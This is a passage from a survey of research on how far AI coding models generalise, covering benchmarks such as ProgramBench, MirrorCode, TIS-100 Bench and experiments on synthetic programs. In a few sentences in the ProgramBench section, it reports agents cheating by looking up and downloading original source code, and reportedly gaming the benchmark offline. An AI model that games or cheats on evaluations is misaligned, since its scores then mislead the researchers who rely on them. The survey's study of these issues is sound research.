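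Examples in the prompt helped more with a language closer to Python. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815, comparing ordinary prompts with agents in coding tools. Sharma and Chopra report that examples in that study raised accuracy on Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, a much larger gain than in their own tests. They argue that this is because all four languages derive from Python and Pyth's syntax is nearly identical to Python's, so the examples let a model use what it already knows.

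Pyth's operations correspond closely to Python's, so a model mostly has to learn new names for things it can already do. "Nearly identical" still overstates the similarity, since a Pyth program to add up a list can be as short as `sQ`. In Brainfuck, the model has to build the operations itself. This difference is consistent with Sharma and Chopra's view that examples help a model only if it can relate them to something it already knows, but it is equally consistent with Brainfuck simply being harder.

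Both studies used models from early 2026 or earlier. GPT-5.4 has reached the ceiling of the agent version, so the public problems can no longer measure how much better its successors are. Sharma and Chopra planned a first update for 1 November 2026, with at least 40 new private problems and possibly another language. TIS-100, a puzzle game with its own restricted assembly language, could also provide unfamiliar machines.

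### Rare languages with real users

Some languages, which researchers call low-resource, are rare in training data but designed for practical work. They make it easier to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. ScatterAI's *LLMs That Ace Python Collapse on a General-Purpose Language* describes a benchmark for one of them, Cangjie, with 248 problems that researchers translated by hand from HumanEval and another Python benchmark. It reports that models do sharply worse in Cangjie. Because Cangjie is an ordinary general-purpose language, this result is better evidence that scarce training data hurts performance than any score in Brainfuck.

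Performance also differs between more common languages, as Ivanova and colleagues found when they tested 24 models on the same contest problems in 12 languages. They also found signs of contamination in some languages but not others. A model may therefore have seen a problem's solution in Python and still have to work it out, or at least translate it, in another language.

The gap shrinks with training. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve small models in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025) compared four ways of helping models without retraining them and found access to tools particularly effective. ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’* reports that researchers at the University of Southern California developed a technique that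 let GPT-5 improve its own work in Idris, a language with little available data.

These improvements are useful to programmers, but they have different implications for abstraction. If a model gets better at Fortran by training on Fortran, it may only be learning patterns it lacked. If it gets better during a single session with tools, its parameters haven't changed, so it must be applying what it already knew to what it has just found out, which is much better evidence of transfer.

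The largest programs in low-resource languages come from two tests in OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026). In the first, MultiLangBench, a model has to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, including COBOL and Fortran. The engine must be compatible with SQLite, a database program that runs inside many other applications. In the second, a model has to translate an existing COBOL program into another language without changing its behaviour. COBOL still supports more than 40% of online banking systems, and important business rules in such systems sometimes exist only in the code.

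GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4% of the tests on MultiLangBench, according to *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026). This average gives credit for partly working programs, whereas a program in the esoteric languages scored nothing if it failed a single test. An engine that passes 87% of its tests may still be unusable as a database. But a database engine is far more complicated than any of the 80 problems, because it has to parse queries, store tables and keep its data consistent, and these parts have to work together.

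The result is strong evidence that the model can carry the design of a large program into languages with relatively little public code, but weaker evidence that it can work out such a design itself. SQLite's source code and a great deal of writing about how it works are public, so GPT-6 Astra probably knew the architecture in detail before it wrote any COBOL. ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild programs from their behaviour, also changes the implementation language for this sort of reason. Writing SQLite in COBOL would therefore mean recalling the design rather than working it out, but it would still count as abstraction, because the model would have to remember the design in a form that doesn't depend on C, SQLite's original language.

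## Can models rebuild a program from its behaviour?

In a rebuilding test, an agent receives a working program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. It has to work out the program's rules by experiment and then write a replacement that passes hidden tests. The two main benchmarks of this kind appeared in 2026. ProgramBench comes from Meta, and MirrorCode from Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own.

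### One round of experiment

Suppose the program is a small command-line tool (one that the user runs by typing its name) called `ranges`. Its documentation is a single line, "Shortens a list of whole numbers". The agent types `ranges 1 2 3 7` and gets `1-3,7`. It guesses that the tool joins consecutive numbers with a hyphen, and writes this draft:

```python
def ranges(nums):
    out, start = [], nums[0]
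    for prev, n in zip(nums, nums[1:] + [None]):
        if n != prev + 1:
            out.append(str(start) if start == prev else f"{start}-{prev}")
            start = n
    return ",".join(out)
```

The draft gives the right answer for the first input, so the agent tries both programs on some others:

| Input | Original | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| `1 2 3 7` | `1-3,7` | `1-3,7` |
| `4 5` | `4,5` | `4-5` |
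| `3 1 2` | `1-3` | `3,1-2` |
| `5 5 6 7` | `5-7` | `5,5-7` |

The second row suggests that the original uses a hyphen only for three or more numbers. The last two rows suggest that it first sorts the numbers and drops repeats. To check the guess about hyphens, the agent tries `4 5 6` and gets `4-6`. It then adds `nums = sorted(set(nums))` at the top of the function, changes the rule for hyphens, and looks for other inputs where its draft and the original disagree. The draft still crashes on an empty list, and the agent doesn't yet know what the original does there. It also hasn't tried `-1 0 1`, where the tool might parse `-1` as an option.

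This comes close to abstract program modelling because the agent has no program text to imitate. Infinitely many programs would produce the same outputs for the inputs it has tried, including one that just looks them up in a table. To handle new inputs, the replacement has to follow the rule behind those outputs, so the agent must choose experiments that distinguish between possible rules. But both benchmarks use open-source programs, so an agent might skip most of this work by recognising the tool and remembering its source code.

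### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 programs from GitHub, all but two written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The median program has 8,635 lines of code. The smallest has 212, and the larger ones include SQLite, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The agent has no internet access, and file permissions stop it from turning the program back into source code. It can write the replacement in any language.

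An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the hidden tests. It read each program's source code, ran the program, recorded the results, and kept adding tests to reach lines that earlier ones had missed. It also reused suitable tests from the original projects. Yang and colleagues then discarded any test that the original program didn't pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests covered 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests.

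None of the nine models in the first results, from May 2026, passed every test for any program. These are five of them:

| Model | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Model calls per program | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
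| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Passing every test is a demanding standard. If a replacement had a 99.5% chance of passing each test, and its errors were independent, it would pass all 770 only about 2% of the time (0.995⁷⁷⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, which makes a perfect score more likely, but a replacement that overlooks even one tested behaviour still fails.

The tests may also be unfair, because the agent that wrote them had read the source code and could test odd cases that nobody would think to try without seeing it. Yang and colleagues reply that the agent being tested can always discover the right behaviour by running the original program on the same input, and they regard hunting for obscure behaviour as part of the challenge. Their audit found no tests that used options missing from the documentation.

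That makes the tasks possible in principle, but a program like FFmpeg handles so many file formats that exploring all its behaviour would be very hard in practice. Yang and colleagues didn't test any human programmers, but they guess that an average task would take a person or a team days, if not weeks or months. The agents had six hours. A model could therefore understand most of a program well and still score zero because it hadn't explored the rest.

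### Experimenting before coding

Agents rarely ran out of time, though, and they submitted their programs voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in one step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. An agent that works this way skips revision, so its score is a poor guide to what it could have worked out with more persistence.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested at which stage extra agents help most. A lead agent running GPT-5.6 Sol handed out work to other agents during planning, coding, checking or all three. Planning included probing the original program. Using the other agents only for planning raised the average score as much as using them at all three stages, at half the cost.

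On Commit0, a benchmark that supplies a code outline and tests, help with coding improved results the most. The contrast suggests that on ProgramBench, not knowing what the program does limits agents more than difficulty writing code. Planning also included design work, so the gain may not all come from probing.

Samway and colleagues also replaced the helpers with a much cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna. These helpers were still useful as planners, but using them as coders lowered the score below what Sol achieved alone. This suggests that a weaker model can collect useful observations, but a stronger one is needed to turn them into a program that works as a whole.

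### A forced change of language

To make recall harder, Yang and colleagues repeated the test but barred agents from using the original program's language. If the models had been reproducing the original source code from memory, their scores should have fallen. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 got noticeably worse, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other four models stayed about the same.

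Yang and colleagues suggest that models are bad at choosing the language that suits them, so the rule pushed some of them into a better one. Python's share of the runs rose from 36% to 51%. The Opus models may have lost points for the opposite reason, because they had to give up a language they write well. Separating this effect from recall would require programs that no model could have memorised, to measure how much a change of language alone lowers scores.

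The models had already picked a different language in half of the original runs, which also limited the rule's effect. The rule blocks little beyond recitation, since a model can still write a remembered design in another language.

The first success came within a week of the paper's publication. In *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. GPT-5.5 could evidently use whatever information it had about the program in more than one language.

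### One large file

The replacements look quite unlike the originals, even when they work fairly well. Yang and colleagues found that, in the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median replacement had 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the original, and three files instead of 15. Four models that they studied more closely wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the human programmers, and the models' functions were longer on average.

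This has little bearing on whether the models understood the program abstractly. Programmers divide code into files largely so that other people can navigate and change it later. The agents didn't need to do this, because the tests checked only behaviour and nobody was going to maintain the code. Python also tends to need fewer lines than C, and some of the replacements are presumably shorter because they lack features.

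The shortage of functions is more worrying. A programmer who notices that two parts of a program follow the same rule usually writes it once, as a function, and uses it in both places. But the counts don't show whether the models' long functions contain repeated code. Asking for a change afterwards would be more informative. If `ranges` had to start using hyphens for two numbers instead of three, a well-organised replacement would need only one edit.

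If anything, the layout counts slightly against recitation, since a model that replayed the original code would probably reproduce its structure as well.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a smaller benchmark with 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and biology. The agents again have no internet access and can run the original program but not read its code. Unlike on ProgramBench, they also get some of the tests and a tool for running their code on them. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden, so a replacement that only stores the answers to the visible tests will fail. A program counts as solved only if the replacement's output matches the original's exactly on every test. The replacement is scored in a separate environment without the original, so it can't secretly run it.

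Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, at the launch in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Clark (2026) reports further results in *Import AI 466*. Across all models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99%. The hardest was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Models also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

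The best-known case is gotree, a toolkit for working with phylogenetic trees, which show how species are related by descent. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR believe that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt it in several programming languages. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only one, for a niche command that edits dates, so gotree doesn't officially count as solved on the benchmark.

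Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple, is larger, at 61,000 lines. In April, Epoch AI thought Opus 4.6 could plausibly rebuild it with a bigger budget, according to Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026). Opus 4.7 later rebuilt it. But line counts can be misleading. Another program has 87,000 lines, but its job is to select and reorder the columns of a table, so most of those lines presumably do something else.

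A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter objected that the programs are basically collections of standard functions, with plenty of examples in the training data and little overall architecture. This seems true of gotree, since an agent can write many of its 40 commands more or less separately. It fits Pkl less well. In an interpreter, the rules for names, values and expressions all affect one another, so one wrong idea about the language can break programs that seem unrelated to it.

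### How much of this is memory?

Epoch AI screened the MirrorCode programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed this screen, and failed to rebuild programs that showed evidence of memorisation.

Recall is unlikely to be the main explanation for these results. If the models had relied mainly on it, they should have succeeded on the programs they remembered and failed on the rest, but the reverse happened. Recall could still have helped, as Epoch AI accepts. Models probably remember famous programs best, and these are often complicated, so a model could fail to rebuild one even though memory had raised its score. A model might also remember how a program works but not its text. A screen that looked only for matching text would miss this, as Meeus and colleagues found with single functions.

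*ReproBAIT* (2026), a related test, shows how hard such checks are to interpret. Its agents rebuild AI tools for biology from a scientific paper or only its abstract. In one check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of 72 attempts and looked for details that were not in the supplied material. It flagged 24 attempts, 17 of them for the same tool, PMPNN. But it flagged more attempts with the full paper (14) than with the abstract alone (10), so some of the supposedly recalled details probably came from the paper.

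The other check measured the share of an agent's code that matched the original in stretches of at least 25 tokens. The highest average was 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 when it rebuilt PMPNN from the abstract. Some of that may well be recall, but nearly 94% of the code had no match of that length.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which presents 50 new tasks in the style of ProgramBench, argues more generally that even if a model has seen a program's source code in training, it may not be able to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. Vetto compares this to the Reversal Curse, the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer the reverse question. For example, it may be able to name a film star's mother but fail to name the star when given the mother's name.

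The analogy is weakened because the agent can often identify the program. In an early trial of ProgramBench with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the project behind one program and downloaded its source code. Yang and colleagues found that the agent could typically identify the project from the program's help text. A model that has identified a program as gotree can try to recall the code from the name instead of working it out from the program's behaviour.

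Even so, Vetto's conclusion is plausible. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the source code of short functions still got most of a function's outputs wrong when given its name. A model recalling a program with thousands of lines has far more chances to make mistakes.

Agents can also cheat by copying source code during the test. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models tested, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. Blocking internet access may not prevent cheating, since Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team has reported agents gaming the benchmark offline.

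### Why the scores are so far apart

Opus 4.7 solved nothing on ProgramBench and 56% of MirrorCode, although both benchmarks require a replacement to pass every test. The conditions were very different:

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two-thirds |
| Limits | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | Usually 1 billion tokens or more |
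| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $3.81 on average | $251 for gotree |
| Solved by Opus 4.7 | 0% | 56% |

It's hard to tell how much each difference matters, because the programs differ too. The visible tests are probably important, because the agent can learn from them what kinds of input matter and, when one fails, that it isn't finished. On ProgramBench, an agent has to decide for itself when its copy is good enough, and the first models usually stopped long before they had to. The visible tests also make MirrorCode a weaker test of inferring rules by experiment, since the agent doesn't have to collect as many observations itself.

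The budget also matters, but only if the agent uses it. One of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a harness in which a controller reviews progress after each round of work, considers what to do next and assigns the work to other agents. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.5% of the tests in this harness, 13.5 points more than the 58.0% it passed in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Opus 4.8 gained only 1.7 points, from 65.5% in Claude Code to 67.2%.

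These percentages look far better than the earlier ones partly because they count individual tests instead of whole programs. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed isn't a reliable measure of how much of the program works. If ten tests check the same behaviour, an agent gets ten times the credit for reproducing it, so Vetto removes tests that repeat one another.

Claude Fable 5's safeguards redirect some requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened with all of ProgramBench, perhaps because the instructions describe the task as reverse engineering. A ProgramBench score for Fable 5 from that time would therefore measure Opus 4.8.

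Dahal and colleagues published their results on 30 September 2026. Epoch AI reported that the best MirrorCode score was still 56% in early July. Neither figure covers Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which would probably do better. Comparing MirrorCode scores over time takes some care because the leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, while the original paper used all 25 programs and mostly a tenth of that token budget.

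## How far beyond known training data do models generalise?

The Brainfuck problems, the COBOL database and gotree were all new to the models in some respect, but nobody can say how new. To find out, a researcher would need the distance from a test problem t to the closest item in the training data:

distance(t) = min d(t, x), over every training item x

where d measures how much two programs differ. Searching only some of the items can make this minimum too large but never too small. A partial search can therefore show that a problem is close to the training data, but not that it is far away. Even for Olmo 3, whose data are public, Spiesberger and colleagues searched only 1% of the pretraining text.

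To know exactly what a model was trained on, researchers can train a small one from scratch on programs they generated themselves. But this model is much weaker than the ones people use.

### Every program with up to six operators

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, did this with arithmetic. Their programs take one number, x, and apply up to six operators from a list of nine: `+`, `−`, `×`, `/`, sin, cos, exp, log and square root. The grammar has no constants, but programs can compute them, since x − x is 0 and exp(x − x) is 1. The researchers generated every such program and removed those that gave too few valid results for inputs between −10 and 10, which left about seven million.

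They then grouped programs with equal outputs. For example, log(exp(x)) and (x + x) − x are in the same group because both return x. The paper's example, √(x × x) and x, works only if x isn't negative. In the main experiments, every program in a group stayed in the data.

Those two expressions behave identically but have no operator in common, so Voigt and colleagues measure behaviour and structure separately. For behaviour, they run a program on evenly spaced inputs and standardise its list of outputs, y:

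z = (y − m) / s

where m is the mean of the outputs and s is their standard deviation. They compress z to a list of 32 numbers, B, and take the straight-line distance between two programs' lists:

behavioural distance = |B(p) − B(q)|

Standardising keeps the shape of a curve but not its scale. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the program x returns (−1, 0, 1) and x + x returns (−2, 0, 2), but both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The distance between the two programs is therefore zero, although they compute different functions. The outputs of x × x become (0.71, −1.41, 0.71), which is a different shape.

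For structure, the researchers cut each program's syntax tree into small overlapping pieces and count how often each piece occurs. They compress the counts to 32 numbers and scale the list to length 1. If S is the result,

structural distance = |S(p) − S(q)|

Programs built from similar pieces are close together, whatever they compute.

Each model trained on a million programs. Given 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden program, it had to write a program that reproduced them all. The largest model had eight layers and about 14 million parameters, estimated by the usual rule of thumb.

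### Density and support

Density generalisation is the ability to handle a change in how common different programs are when the training data cover the whole range of programs, whereas support generalisation is the ability to handle programs from a region that the training data leave out.

To test density generalisation, Voigt and colleagues made one training set that was spread evenly over behaviours and another spread evenly over structures. A third, "diverse" set drew evenly from the groups of equal-output programs, to vary both. These are the pass@1 scores, in percent:

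| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Spread over behaviours | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Spread over structures | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

The paper reports that diverse training raised scores on unfamiliar distributions from about 10% to about 19%. The lower score is from the behaviour-trained model, which did worst outside its own kind of test. Diverse training added only one to six points over the structure-trained model.

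For support generalisation, the researchers found the centre of all the programs and drew a boundary around the nearest 80%. They trained models on programs inside the boundary and tested them on unseen programs from both sides. They did this once with behavioural distance and once with structural distance:

| Boundary | Attempts | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
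| Behaviour | 10 | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Structure | 1 | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Structure | 10 | 41.6% | 30.5% |

New behaviour did not lower the models' scores, but new structure lowered them by 5.8 points with one attempt. The paper reports this as a relative drop of over 30%.

Programs with structures outside the boundary are probably not much harder in themselves, because the model with diverse training did as well on the structure test as on the others. Training a model on programs from both sides of the boundary and testing it only on those outside would have settled the question, but no model was tested this way.

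A bigger problem is that any program with the right outputs counts as correct. If the hidden program is an unusual way of writing x, a model can answer with log(exp(x)), which it may have copied from its training data. The test doesn't always require a new structure, so some of the successes may be recitation.

Voigt and colleagues addressed this in a supplementary experiment that kept only the shortest program for each behaviour. The best score fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. This suggests that the equivalent programs had helped a great deal, although the training set was also ten times smaller. The structural drop grew to 56%, but that was a fall from only about four solved problems in a thousand to two.

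Larger models did better, in a pattern that the researchers describe as log-linear:

score = a + b · log(C)

where C is the computing power spent on training, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same number of points. If the first tenfold increase adds four points, it takes a hundredfold increase to add eight. The structural gap didn't close as the models grew.

Voigt and colleagues overstate this by calling it a fundamental bottleneck. Their models had only two to eight layers, and the linear trend can't continue forever because scores stop at 100%.

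### Languages drawn at random

Researchers can't measure how far a task is from a large commercial model's training data, but they can avoid choosing familiar tasks. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) drew tasks at random from the 78,786 finite automata with three states. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. In this study, each state outputs 0 or 1.

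Suppose a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the machine outputs 1 whenever the running total is divisible by 3. One text might be

```
b0c1b0b0b
```

and the model must supply the next output. The total is now 6, so the answer is 1. The previous output isn't enough to work this out, because the fourth and fifth symbols are both `b` after a 0 but have different outputs. The solver has to keep track of a state that the text never shows.

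In the actual test, the text had 30 symbols. Gupta and colleagues compared the models with a simple program that finds earlier occurrences of the last three characters and copies whatever usually came next. It scored 91.1%. Trying every possible automaton scored 96.4%, which is below 100% because some texts don't determine the answer. The last column below shows the models' best scores when the prompt explained that the outputs came from a three-state machine:

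| Model | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 82.9% |
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 96.7% |

Without the explanation, every model did worse than the simple program. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but "not a general theory of language".

The last column makes this less convincing for reasoning models. GPT-5 matched the exhaustive search once it was given the kind of rule to look for, so it could evidently track a hidden state but had trouble inferring that there was one. The simple program didn't need to make that inference, because its designers had already chosen to have it use recent characters.

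GPT-5 did less well on a second task, completing a string so that the machine would accept it. The explanation raised its score from 77.9% to 87.5%, but a similar copying program scored 89.6%. The GPT-5 results come from only 30 automata per task, so small differences mean little.

### Programs from examples

Both studies use forms of programming by example, in which a system receives inputs and outputs and must find the program that turns one into the other. The ARC puzzles pose much the same problem with coloured grids. FlashFill, the best-known commercial system, has filled in columns in Microsoft Excel for years. It searches for programs in a small language designed for editing text.

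In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (2024), Li and Ellis found that ordinary language models were poor at writing programs from examples, but that finetuning helped a lot. Their finetuned version of DeepSeek-Coder beat GPT-4 at writing functions that transform lists, although it usually needed tens or hundreds of drafts, which the system checked against the examples.

The gains shrank on unfamiliar problems. On a set of text-editing tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 76% after finetuning on similar tasks, but 59% after finetuning on a different and generally simpler set. Li and Ellis then let the model attempt new problems without showing it the solutions, and added to its training data any programs it wrote that fitted the examples. This roughly tripled the number of long drawing programs it could find. But the model never solved problems very unlike those it could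 already sometimes solve, although a model finetuned on long programs could solve them.

*PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) uses random tasks inspired by the history of languages, where sounds change in a particular order. Each hidden program is a series of text replacements. If the first rule changes `c` to `b` and the second changes `b` to `x`, then `cab` becomes `bab` and then `xax`. In the opposite order, `cab` becomes `cax` and then `bax`.

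On problems with two to five rules and five examples, GPT-5 found a working series of rules 72.4% of the time. Qwen3-32B scored 41.9% with reasoning and 1.8% without it. On a harder set with 50 examples per problem and much longer series, GPT-5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved fewer than 5% of the hardest problems, even with a lot of computing power.

These failures are weak evidence that the models can't handle new programs. Every problem was new, but text replacement is among the most familiar programming tasks. The long problems also require a very large search. With 52 letters and up to three letters on each side of a rule, there are about 20 billion possible rules, and a solver must find 20 or more that work together. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that conventional search programs would struggle too. When they supplied the right rules for the short problems in the wrong order, GPT-5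 fixed the order 99.7% of the time.

A solved problem can also mislead, because a program simpler than the intended one may fit all the examples. *When Is Program Structure Required?* (2026) addresses this by building problems where no program in a defined class of short programs fits all the examples.

### Can practice teach a new algorithm?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, which here rewards a model for writing programs that work, teaches the model new methods or just makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The main evidence that it doesn't teach new methods is that the model before this training often does as well as the trained one if both get enough attempts.

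In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a case where extra attempts wouldn't help. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The player builds a factory from parts that either remove the first colour on the tape and route the robot according to that colour, or add a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text notation for these factories, so it could not have been in any model's training data.

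In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and solved none. If the puzzles were equally hard, its chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000.

Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced one. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded it for each test its factory passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more training steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

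This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than refine what a model already does. It is weaker evidence that the model discovered an algorithm, because using a few states to search for a pattern is a textbook exercise. The model may have known the method already and learned to express it in the new notation. On a harder family of problems, the same training never produced a complete solution.

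Training on related puzzles helped only if they had the right structure. Puzzles about repeating patterns prepared the model for the pattern-search family, but puzzles of similar difficulty about comparing numbers did not.

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. Each training problem had one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. The results depended on what was new:

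| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same kind, slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Same kind, much harder | Under 10% |
| New combinations of two complications | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion | Near 0% |

The model had solved almost none of the combined problems before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining was fairly easy because joining two pieces of simulation code doesn't require a new idea.

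The last row is harder to interpret. It includes a ball that bounces straight up and down forever, which a fully correct simulator should handle like any other motion. The failures may therefore come from flaws in the programs rather than the models' inability to invent something.

Other studies also find that models recombine skills more easily than they acquire new ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and write expressions with tree shapes they hadn't practised. Voigt and colleagues' models did worse when faced with this kind of structural novelty.

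The Countdown models still had more trouble with expressions that nest to the right, such as `2 + (6 × (8 − 5))`, than with those that nest to the left, such as `((8 − 5) × 6) + 2`. This may be because a model that writes from left to right must choose the outer operations before it has worked out the inner ones.

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding final answers helped models with complex new combinations, partly by reducing their bias towards combinations that were common in training. But *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found little transfer when a task needed a new operation. Training models to build search trees, which keep single numbers in order, didn't help them much when they had to build a version for points with two coordinates. The training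 also brought only modest gains when the same tasks appeared in realistic descriptions.

### From small models to current systems

The experiment by Voigt and colleagues had the best measurements but used the least realistic models. Meta's Code World Model, which isn't among the leading systems, is over 2,000 times larger than the largest model they trained. Their results therefore can't show whether the structural gap would persist in models that large.

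Their models were also trained only on arithmetic expressions. Current models are trained on a vast amount of public code, so they encounter far fewer new structures. Voigt and colleagues think this explains why models can score above 90% on popular benchmarks, since almost every problem is close to something in the training data. Consistent with this, duplicates of every MBPP problem were found in Olmo 3's training data. But broad training might also teach methods that work far from any example, and an experiment without broad training can't distinguish between these explanations.

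Another important difference is whether models reason before answering. Voigt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only direct answers, which can understate a model's ability. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's score on text replacements rose from 1.8% to 41.9%. On the automata, only the two reasoning models did better when given the kind of rule.

The small models couldn't run their programs either. Many of their wrong answers were close to the right curve, and running them on the 1,000 examples the models had would have exposed the error. With diverse training, the score on the diverse test rose from 19.3% with one attempt to 47.1% with ten. A system with an interpreter could reach 47.1% by running all ten programs and keeping one that fits the examples. GPT-5.4's results in esoteric languages show how much more a capable agent can gain from tools.

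The claim that models of this type can't extrapolate to new structures therefore doesn't apply to current systems, and the Countdown results are evidence against it even for models without tools. The 30% drop and the slope of the log-linear curve describe one family of tiny models.

The benefit of varied training data is more likely to hold generally, since the Olmo 3 finetuning study pointed the same way for Python.

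The evidence best supports the conclusion that models recombine known operations more easily than they find new ones. This holds for bouncing balls and search trees, and it is consistent with the arithmetic models handling new behaviour better than new structure. However, it doesn't show that models can't find new operations. The bouncing-ball model had 4 billion parameters and no tools, and the newest commercial models in the random-task studies date from 2025, so neither result shows how large the difference is for the leading agents of late 2026.

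## Have models found solutions that no one had published?

Nobody can measure how far a commercial model's answer is from its training data, but comparing the answer with a public list of record-setting programs is a partial substitute. If the model's program is faster than every program on the list, the model can't have copied it from there.

The program may still rely heavily on memorised code. Someone may have posted a better one elsewhere, or the model may have made a small change to one it had memorised. If the shortest known program has 20 instructions and the model has memorised it, the model can set a new record just by removing one instruction that isn't needed.

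### A game with tiny processors

TIS-100 is a puzzle game about programming an imaginary computer in its own assembly language, where each instruction does one small thing. The computer has twelve nodes. Each node is a tiny processor with two registers (slots that hold one number) and room for 15 lines of code. These lines make a node double every number it receives:

```
MOV UP, ACC
ADD ACC
MOV ACC, DOWN
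```

The node takes a number from above, adds it to itself, passes the result down and starts again. Neighbouring nodes have to wait for each other to exchange values.

The game scores a working program on cycles (time steps), nodes and instructions, and lower is better. Splitting the doubling between two nodes can save cycles, but it requires extra code to divide up the numbers. Each puzzle therefore has a set of best trade-offs instead of one best answer, and players have spent a decade recording their solutions on a public leaderboard.

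Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models the game and its manual but not the leaderboard. Each model had one scored attempt at each of 55 puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes to find a working program and improve it. A program counts as a new frontier point if no player's program ties or beats it on all three scores. For example, players might have one program with 100 cycles, 4 nodes and 20 instructions, and another with 140 cycles, 3 nodes and 12 instructions. A program with 120 cycles, 3 nodes and 15 instructions would then be a new point, although it doesn't set a record on any single score.

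The models found 133 new points on 18 of the puzzles, including three outright records for the fewest cycles. Each had to pass 100,000 tests, which makes it unlikely that a program saved time by ignoring rare cases. These are some of the results:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Puzzles with new points | Closeness to players' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55 | 11 | 77.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 | 11 | 78.0 |
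| Gemini 4 Argon | 54 | 8 | 76.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52 | 5 | 70.2 |
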